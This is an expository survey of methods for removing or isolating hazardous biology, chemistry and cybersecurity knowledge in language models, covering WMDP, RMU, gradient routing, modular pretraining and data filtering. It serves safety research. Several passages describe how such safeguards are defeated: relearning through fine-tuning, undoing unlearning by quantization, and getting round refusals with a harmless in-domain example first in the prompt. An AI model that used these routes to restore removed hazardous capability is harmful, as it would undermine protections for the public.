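Most tests of hazardous knowledge use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the conference version has 3,668. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. A public list of truly dangerous questions would help attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of dangerous knowledge.

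Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. The model's answer is the letter (A, B, C or D) with the highest logit. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need, but that a high score doesn't make a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps of an attack. By the same logic, a fall in the score is weak evidence about that ability, because a model could lose the answers and keep all its skill at planning and troubleshooting.

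Some of the cybersecurity questions require the model to reason about code or interpret data, not just recall facts. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) treats WMDP as a test of higher-level reasoning, partly to explain why its method is more sensitive to the choice of layer on WMDP than on a test of memorized facts. Still, picking one of four options takes much less skill than carrying out a long task, where the model has to notice and recover from its own mistakes.

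A model can score low on a test and still contain the answers. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* lowered the cybersecurity score of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 43.1% to 26.5% by redirecting its activations while it ran. The weights stayed the same, so anyone who ran the model without the redirection would get the original score.

A score of exactly 25% may also be too low to aim for, because some of the questions are harmless. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters judged that 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions didn't test dangerous knowledge. If a model guessed on the other 108 and kept its accuracy *a* on the harmless ones, its score would be

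ideal score = (108 × 25% + 20 × *a*) ÷ 128

The model in that study, Gemma 2 9B, started at 58%. Using 58% for *a* gives an ideal score of about 30%, and using 100% gives 37%. The 37% figure may be more accurate, since the harmless questions tended to be more basic.

### The heads that WMDP depends on

Bair and colleagues searched for important attention heads on WMDP as well as on mathematics and code. In Llama 3.1 8B they found only weak localization. The heads for the three hazard domains overlapped, and they found no heads whose removal caused a large drop in performance, whichever search method they used.

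The effect was much larger in the two smaller Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. All three domains shared one or two dominant heads, and ablating just one head reduced the WMDP score to roughly chance. The same ablation also reduced MMLU to chance, while the average on three other general benchmarks held up. The WMDP drop alone therefore doesn't show that this head stored the model's hazardous knowledge.

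The head most likely helps the model handle the question format, which is very similar in WMDP and MMLU. Bair and colleagues call it a "knowledge-based multiple-choice" head. One of the benchmarks on which performance held up also consists of multiple-choice science questions, so the head may matter only for a particular way of presenting or choosing the options. Asking the ablated model the WMDP questions without options would help settle this. If it could still answer them, the ablation would have removed a way of responding rather than the knowledge.

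Bair and colleagues suggest that heads for specific knowledge may appear only in larger models. The weak result in the 8B model offers little support for this idea. It also doesn't show that hazardous knowledge is spread throughout the network, because the search covered only attention heads, and models seem to retrieve many facts in MLPs.

### RMU and the loss of nearby subjects

Along with WMDP, Li and colleagues introduced an unlearning method called RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. RMU makes no attempt to find the components that hold the knowledge. It trains a few layers so that hazardous text produces useless activations while ordinary text produces the same activations as before:

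forget loss = average over hazardous tokens of ‖*h*<sub>new</sub> − *c***u**‖²

retain loss = average over ordinary tokens of ‖*h*<sub>new</sub> − *h*<sub>old</sub>‖²

total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss

Here *h*<sub>old</sub> and *h*<sub>new</sub> are the activations at one layer before and after training, **u** is a fixed random direction, and *c* sets how far the activations should move in that direction. The number *α* sets how strongly training preserves the activations on ordinary text. Large activations in a meaningless direction make it hard for later layers to process the hazardous text.

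The table shows the results for three open models from 2023.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Biology scores fell about twice as much as cybersecurity scores, mainly because they started higher. RMU removed 82% to 89% of the models' biology score above the 25% expected from guessing, and 79% to 84% of their cybersecurity score above that level. Three earlier methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. The one that reduced the biology score most, to 43.8%, also lowered the MMLU score by seven points.

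The overall MMLU score drops only slightly, but the losses are larger in the subjects closest to the hazards. After RMU, Zephyr-7B kept its knowledge of general biology and computer science but lost introductory virology and computer security, and Li and colleagues say that RMU removes too much. The model's cybersecurity score of 28.2% also suggests this. If 20 in 128 questions are harmless, a model that kept Zephyr's original accuracy on those and guessed on the rest would score 28.0%, and it should score higher if the harmless questions are easier than average.

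The choice of text to protect probably explains much of this damage. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and security texts to protect, but RMU worked better with general text from Wikipedia because it had less in common with the hazardous text. The training therefore did nothing to preserve knowledge of virology or computer security.

Harmless knowledge may need more protection in cybersecurity than in biology. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains models on text with the hazardous sentences marked. General text was enough for biosecurity, but for cybersecurity the training also had to include harmless security material. Harmless security knowledge is closer to the hazardous kind, so without that material the model would tend to refuse harmless questions. Li and colleagues didn't try to make models unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the harm to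 general abilities.

Evidence that overlap inside the model causes such losses is more recent. Earlier studies varied the data or the unlearning method and kept the model the same. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) instead varied how entangled the model was, keeping the data and method fixed, and found that unlearning did more collateral damage in more entangled models. Varying entanglement required changing how the models were trained, which may have altered other properties too.

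Li and colleagues also checked whether the knowledge was still inside the models. Linear probes trained on the activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for prompts that would extract an answer succeeded on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but failed on the unlearned version after 2,500. However, later tests reviewed by Barez and colleagues showed that knowledge often persists after unlearning and can return after a little fine-tuning, sometimes even on harmless, unrelated data. Barez and colleagues also cite an analysis that attributes much of RMU's effect to noise that the model adds when it detects a hazardous context, which would make RMU partly a filter inside the model.

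### Unlearning that survives compression

Compression can also undo unlearning. Developers often quantize a model before releasing it, which means rounding its weights so that they take up less memory. With 4 bits per weight, each weight is rounded to one of 16 levels. Unlearning tends to change billions of weights by tiny amounts, so most of them can end up rounded to the same level as they would have been without unlearning.

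Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, estimate how large the changes can be before they harm the material to be kept:

largest change per weight ≈ √(2*ε* ÷ (*n* × *F*))

Here *n* is the number of weights changed, *ε* is the acceptable rise in the loss on that material, and *F* is the average sensitivity of this loss to the weights. If all 8 billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B are changed, with *ε* = 0.02 and *F* around 1, the limit is about 0.000002. The smallest gap between levels is about 0.00084, nearly 400 times larger. By this estimate, changes would be large enough to survive only if they were confined to about 56,000 weights.

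This gives localization a new purpose, since concentrating the changes makes each one larger. Sadhu and colleagues built a method called MANSU on this idea:

1. They use attribution scores to rank the model's MLP layers by their contribution to the right answers on 50 hazardous questions, and select the top ten.
2. They train those layers to get such questions wrong, leaving alone the 1% of weights to which the material to be kept is most sensitive.
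3. They enlarge any change that is too small to survive rounding.

The method changes about 3.2% of the parameters, or roughly 250 million, so the circuit is far larger than 56,000 weights, which is why the last step is necessary. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Domain | Hazardous questions, before | After | After compression | Questions to be kept | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
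| Biology | 76.3% | 43.0% | 39.0% | 76.3% → 52.3% | 60.3% → 57.3% |
| Chemistry | 53.3% | 33.3% | 30.7% | 53.3% → 39.8% | 60.3% → 58.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 47.7% | 32.3% | 31.3% | 47.7% → 39.1% | 60.3% → 58.6% |

Compression lowered the scores on hazardous questions a little further instead of restoring them. By contrast, when Sadhu and colleagues trained the whole model to get the biology questions wrong, compression raised its score on those questions from 26% to 31%. That model's MMLU score had already fallen to about chance before compression.

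But MANSU doesn't separate hazardous questions well from the questions in the same domain that the model should still be able to answer. When these retained questions are the only control, its specificity is 0.58 for biology, 0.60 for chemistry and 0.64 for cybersecurity, where 0.50 would mean equal damage to both sets. Sadhu and colleagues initially define success as keeping performance on the retained material within two points of the original, but in biology it fell by 24 points. The intact model also scores the same on both sets within each domain, which is odd if the sets are really different.

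The study offers some evidence that finding the right layers helps. When Sadhu and colleagues used a random circuit of the same size, the biology score fell only to 50.0% and MMLU fell to 47.0%, so the model forgot less biology and lost more general ability. However, they report only one random selection, and leaving out the last step lowered MMLU by about as much, which is surprising because that step only makes the changes larger. The advantage of the chosen circuit may therefore depend on something other than where the knowledge is.

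MANSU was less effective on Qwen-3-8B, where the cybersecurity score fell from 53.7% to 49.7%, or 46.4% after compression. All the hazard tests were multiple-choice, and Sadhu and colleagues say open-ended tasks need separate validation.

### Refusing without forgetting

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, deals directly with the problem of nearby subjects. The method uses pairs of requests from the same domain, one hazardous and one harmless, such as a request to exploit a flaw and a request to check that a repair works. It records the model's activations on the harmless requests and finds the main directions, *V*, that account for 95% of their squared size. It then allows only changes to the weights that ignore those directions:

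*W′* = *W* + Δ*W* (*I* − *VV*ᵀ)

If an activation is a combination of the directions in *V*, the part in brackets maps it to zero, so the layer's output stays the same. ROME protects unrelated facts in a similar way.

In the last quarter of the layers, where Ronchetti made the edits, the main directions used by harmless requests took up only 8% of the dimensions on average, which leaves room for an edit that avoids them. But hazardous activations may largely use those same directions, so spare dimensions alone don't guarantee that the method can remove anything.

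The more effective of two versions trains a small addition to the weights that makes hazardous text less likely. The table shows its results for four models.

| Model | Hazardous requests answered | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |
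| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |

After training, Qwen3.5-4B refused far more hazardous requests but could still answer almost as many WMDP questions. Granite-4.2-3B could answer fewer WMDP questions, but its MMLU score also fell by 20 points. SmolLM3-3B rarely refused anything before or after training. This suggests that the method strengthens an existing tendency to refuse, and Ronchetti accepts that it mainly steers models toward refusal without erasing the facts.

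All four models still answered at least 99.6% of the harmless requests, but that rate doesn't measure the quality of the answers. Granite-4.2-3B answered 99.8% of them even though its MMLU score fell. A security engineer would need to know whether the answers were still correct.

The refusals were also easier to get around when the prompt began with one harmless example from the same domain. In a separate test, the trained Qwen model answered 15.8% of hazardous requests asked this way, compared with 1.5% of those asked directly. Its WMDP score didn't recover during 100 steps of further training on hazardous text, but this is weak evidence that it resists relearning, because unlearning had lowered the score by only 1.2 points, or about 24 of the 1,987 questions.

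### Controlling access instead

If harmful and legitimate uses need the same competence, a developer can leave it in the model and control who can use it. Wybitul (2025) argues for this in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, on the grounds that the harm in a request often depends on who is asking and why. The same question about how antibodies recognize a virus could come from a vaccine researcher or an attacker. Unlearning affects both alike, and a model that judges only the text of a conversation has to rely on what the user claims.

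Wybitul proposes that experts sort sensitive topics into risk categories and that a system check each output against those categories. For moderate risks, users would have to prove their identity, which costs less than two dollars per person with existing services. For high risks, they would need a professional credential, such as a biosafety certificate. The system would refuse anyone else.

Requiring a credential for sensitive questions would also make it harder for a user to split a harmful request into a series of ordinary-looking questions, each of which would pass a filter that looks only for obvious harm. Such an attack resembles the problem that worries Barez and colleagues, in which a model combines harmless parts into a harmful capability.

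Access control avoids having to separate skills inside the network, but it still needs a filter that can tell sensitive outputs from ordinary ones. That is probably easier, since activations can distinguish school mathematics from Python almost perfectly, even though ablation often damages several skills at once. Mistakes are also easier to correct, because a developer can adjust the filter without retraining the model.

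The burden on legitimate users depends on the domain. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The figure for cybersecurity could be much higher, since ordinary programming often involves security. Verification also links people's identities to their questions, and it could exclude researchers in countries that don't issue the required certificates. Wybitul hasn't tested the proposal.

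Access control and unlearning can work together. Li and colleagues suggest giving the public an unlearned model and giving approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, the original.

In 2026, leading developers vary the safeguards around a model. Anthropic offers one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. These safeguards don't show whether either company has tried to remove the underlying abilities.

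Such controls work only while the developer decides how people run the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run it without the checks. For openly released or stolen models, protection therefore depends on what the weights contain and how easily further training can restore what is missing.

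## Making competence separable during training

Unlearning begins with a model that has already learned something hazardous. Developers who control the training run can instead direct what the model learns from hazardous text into a part of the network that they later delete, or they can leave the text out of the training data. If either works, even someone with a copy of the weights has to teach the model the competence.

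The experimenter chooses which part of the model will hold the competence, so she doesn't have to search for it later, but she doesn't fully control what that part learns. Hazardous text teaches facts, domain procedures and general skills together, and the basic operations that harmless text also teaches could end up in that part or in the rest of the model.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, developed the method that later studies build on. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient for every weight, and every weight moves a little to reduce the error on that example. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, depending on the example. Gradients travel backwards through the network from the loss, so the signal that reaches a component *v* comes from all the components *u* that use its output:

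routed gradient at *v* = Σ<sub>*u*</sub> *α*<sub>*uv*</sub> × (routed gradient at *u*) × (effect of *v* on *u*)

Setting every *α* to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one of them to 0 blocks that path for the current example. The forward pass doesn't change, so the model still uses all its components to process the example, but only some of them learn from it.

To remove a topic from a small model, Cloud and colleagues did the following:

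1. They added extra neurons to some layers of an untrained model with 28 million parameters.
2. They labeled every children's story in the training data that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, which was 20% of the data.
3. They trained the model on all the stories. On selected tokens in the labeled ones, they lowered the learning rate of the original parts of those layers, sometimes to below zero, so that mainly the extra neurons learned from them. All other tokens trained the model normally.
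4. They deleted the extra neurons and trained the model briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

When every forest story was labeled, filtering those stories out of training produced the model that best resisted retraining. Gradient routing matched RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, after a correction for the general damage gradient routing had done. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed the topic better than filtering did, but it also made the model worse on the other stories, and this harm grew with the amount of text routed.

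Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to an effect they call absorption. Filtering leaves unlabeled forest stories in the training data, so the whole model learns from them. With gradient routing, training on the labeled stories teaches the extra neurons to predict text about forests. These neurons then help predict the unlabeled stories too, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct. In a separate experiment, only the token "California" was routed to one dimension of the residual stream, but that dimension also became associated with related tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

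Absorption could cause trouble for skills because it is not limited to unwanted material. If the labeled text teaches a general skill as well as a topic, the extra neurons may learn part of that skill, and the model may come to rely on them for harmless text. An experiment by Cloud and colleagues on a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, shows signs of this. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "influenza", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons greatly increased the loss on ordinary web text as well as on biology papers, so the neurons were evidently used for more than virology.

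Retraining repaired most of the general damage. After 32 steps of training on web text and a little retraining on two biology papers, loss was still 0.182 above its original value on biology papers, but only 0.032 above it on web text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens lowered the biology increase only slightly, to 0.171, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens. However, loss measures how well the model predicts text on a subject, which doesn't distinguish knowing the facts of virology from being able to reason about them.

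Gradient routing can also separate behaviors. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to walk to two kinds of target on a small grid, with a separate module for each, and could then steer it toward one kind by using only that module. Since each module received the whole grid as input, each could learn to navigate on its own. If so, the method separated the two behaviors by duplicating the navigation skill they share. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to language models that learn from rewards. When the method detects unintended behavior, it blocks the update to one add-on module and doubles the update to another, which the developer can remove. This targets a tendency of the model, which may not require any special competence.

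### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changes how the blocking works. The original version interrupts gradients as they pass back through the network, which also distorts the gradients that reach earlier layers. The new version, selective gradient masking, calculates all the gradients normally and then discards those for the weights that shouldn't learn from the example. It divides the training text into three groups.

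| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as unwanted | Whole model | Removable weights only |
| Labeled as wanted | Removable weights set to zero | Retained weights only |
| Unlabeled or uncertain | Whole model | All weights |

The second row teaches the model to manage without the removable weights. After training, the experimenter sets those weights to zero for good.

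In the larger of two experiments, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. The removable part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. They compared this with two ways of filtering the training data. The weak filter left out articles a classifier labeled as biology, and the strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

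Each loss was converted into a compute penalty, which is how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A 99% penalty on biology means that an ordinary model would reach that loss with 1% of its training.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
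| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters make training on general knowledge more efficient because the compute they save on biology goes into other articles. Selective gradient masking makes it 5% less efficient, though Shilov and colleagues also give the figure as 6%.

The middle column shows that masking did far more harm to the neighboring subjects than the weak filter did, even though both used the same biology labels. A likely explanation is that the removable weights absorbed biology from unlabeled articles on medicine and chemistry. Some of this is intended, since a medical article can contain a lot of biology. But if those weights also absorbed whatever else the subjects have in common, deleting them would remove that too, and we can't distinguish the two effects from the losses alone.

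The masked model relearned biology slowly. Retraining it to the biology loss of an ordinary model took 92 million tokens, the same as for the strict filter and slightly more than the 85 million for the weak filter. By contrast, RMU's effect disappeared after retraining on 13 million tokens of biology text.

The smaller experiment targeted something closer to a skill. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its Spanish. Writing a new Spanish sentence requires applying grammar as well as recalling words. The stories were the same in both languages, so an understanding of their plots would be useful for both. Training on English with the removable weights set to zero would tend to put that shared understanding in the retained weights, so deleting the removable weights would mainly remove what is specific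 to Spanish.

This experiment also measured how well the method tolerates missing labels. Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish text unlabeled, or 144 million tokens. After they deleted the removable weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens:

leakage = 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 1, because the model would learn from all of it normally. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but even the largest is tiny.

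### The price of isolation

If related tasks benefit from shared parts, isolating one of them should make it harder to learn. This happened in Shilov and colleagues' model, which was poor at biology even before they deleted anything, with a compute penalty of 85%. They then widened the removable part to 256 neurons per layer and let biology text also update some shared weights (the token embeddings and the second matrix of each MLP). The penalty before deletion fell to 30%, and the penalty after deletion was 88%. The extra neurons may account for some of the improvement.

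Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, varied the amount of sharing directly. Their method, GRAM, adds a small MLP module for each sensitive domain alongside the main MLP in every layer:

*h*<sub>out</sub> = Core(*h*) + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *m*<sub>*i*</sub> × Module<sub>*i*</sub>(*h*)

Here *m*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if it is off. Text from domain *i* always trains module *i* and, with a chosen probability, also trains the shared part of the model. A developer can train one model and switch modules on for approved users, as Wybitul's proposal for access control would require.

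They tested this probability on children's stories sorted into 48 topics, four of which were in modules. The table gives compute ratios. A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as a fully trained ordinary model, and 0.7 means it is as good as an ordinary model after 70% of its training.

| Chance that a topic's stories train the shared part | Other stories | Topic, module on | Topic, module off | Topic, module off, after retraining |
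|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

More sharing made the model better at everything, including the topics it was supposed to lose. An experimenter can therefore adjust the effect that the composition argument describes. Setting the probability to zero still left the fourth column far from zero, because the shared part learned most of what it takes to write any story from the other 44 topics. Filtering has the same limit. When Roland and colleagues left out all of a topic's stories, the ratio was still 0.78, about the same as GRAM's 0.77 at the setting they chose for the comparison.

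An earlier method called DEMix, which gives each domain its own MLP in every layer and has no shared MLP, performed badly. It reached a ratio of only 0.25 on the other stories and 0.18 on the topics it was supposed to keep. Roland and colleagues attribute this to each domain's MLP having to learn basic language for itself, often from little text. A useful model therefore has to store the shared primitives in the part that every user gets.

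### Leaving the text out

Filtering the training data is simpler, since it needs no change to the network. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested it on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms by having another language model extract them from 15,231 papers on hazardous areas of biology. Their strong filter dropped every document with at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The weak filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it dropped such documents only if a trained classifier also flagged them.

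Two versions of the biology questions in WMDP measured hazardous knowledge. The multiple-choice version excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the completion version, the experimenters gave the model each answer separately and checked which one it rated most likely.

| Training data | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, completion | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
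|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored about at chance, roughly 25%, on the completion questions, but on multiple choice they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin above chance. Seeing the options together may let a model rule out implausible answers using general biology knowledge and practice with tests, neither of which the filter removes.

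The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. O'Brien and colleagues note that this isn't a large amount in absolute terms, but they expect good training text to be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. They also tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents with false information about biological threats, but this failed and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

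Filtering seems to become more effective in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens of medical text, which harmed other abilities less than removing whole documents. With filtering, their largest models needed 7,000 times as much compute to learn the medical domain. Roland and colleagues found a similar trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models improve on a domain mainly by learning language in general, while large models learn more that is specific to the domain. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether this extends to models trained on biological sequences.

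These trends are about knowledge of a subject. The loss on medical text wouldn't necessarily show whether a larger model could work out what the filter removed.

Filtering depends heavily on good labels. Roland and colleagues found that when only half the text was labeled, a filtered model still had a compute ratio of 0.85 on the domains it was supposed to lack, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. GRAM's removable modules absorbed much of what the filter missed.

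### Supplying the missing facts

If filtering removes facts but leaves the skill of using them, a filtered model should do well when given the facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that another language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert who hadn't read the abstract but trivial for one who had. The models answered the questions with and without the abstract in the prompt.

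Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the abstract, so the filter had removed information but not the ability to find and use it in a text. A filtered model could therefore use web search to make up for the missing information, though O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper may not need the model's help.

However, the abstracts made the answers trivial to pick out, so the task required only reading comprehension, which a model can learn from almost any text. The result doesn't show whether the filtered models could plan an experiment or work out why one had failed. The filter may have weakened those skills, because scientific papers describe methods as well as findings.

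A better test would give filtered and unfiltered models all the facts they need to solve a harmless laboratory problem in a filtered field, then compare how well they solve it. If the filtered models did just as well, the procedures must have survived filtering or come from other text. If they did worse, the filter had removed more than facts.

Circuit breaking, a method applied after training, trains small additions to the model that push its activations on hazardous text away from their usual directions. Unlike filtering, it made models resist answering even when the abstract was in the prompt. But no defense, alone or combined with filtering, withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. Circuit breaking apparently stops a model from using its reading skill on certain subjects without removing the skill, so retraining can restore its use.

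O'Brien and colleagues also hypothesize that filtering works for hazardous biology, but has done less well at preventing toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, while toxic language takes no precise knowledge. Skills don't fit neatly into either category. Writing a working program, for example, takes precision, but the documents that teach it are common.

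### Cybersecurity and code

That is a serious obstacle in cybersecurity, where much of the competence is reading and writing code. GRAM's cybersecurity module is one of the few attempts to isolate this domain during training. Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on four sensitive domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and programs in Lisp, a relatively rare programming language. Each domain had about 40 million tokens. Averaged over the domains, GRAM came close to matching separately filtered models.

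The cybersecurity text consisted of research papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems. The core data contained 2.4 billion tokens of code in languages other than Lisp, 60 times as much text as the cybersecurity module received. The model's general ability to follow a program could therefore develop in the core, where switching off the module wouldn't affect it. Similarly, the Lisp module can hold the language's syntax and common functions while the core learns loops, data structures and other features that Lisp shares with Python.

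Roland and colleagues found that switching off a module increased the loss mostly on a small set of domain-specific tokens, which is consistent with this view. If the module had held a general skill, we would expect the increase to spread across more tokens, although a skill can also matter at only a few points in a text. All these results measure how well the model predicts text, so they don't show whether a model with its cybersecurity module switched off could find a flaw in a program.

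Moving code into the removable part would be more thorough, but ordinary users would then lose the model's programming ability. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate an unwanted capability from a wanted one when the two overlap substantially. Cloud and colleagues concede the same about gradient routing, though they hope it will make the trade-off less severe.

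ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cybersecurity capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder reported a big improvement in the model's coding. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged its cybersecurity ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

Better coding would normally make a model better at finding flaws, so a flat result in cybersecurity might mean the attempt had some effect. This is weak evidence because the two models being compared differ in many other ways. A proper test would compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained identically except for this intervention, then retrain both on security tasks to see how quickly any gap closed. Anthropic also released the model with safeguards that detect and block high-risk cybersecurity requests.
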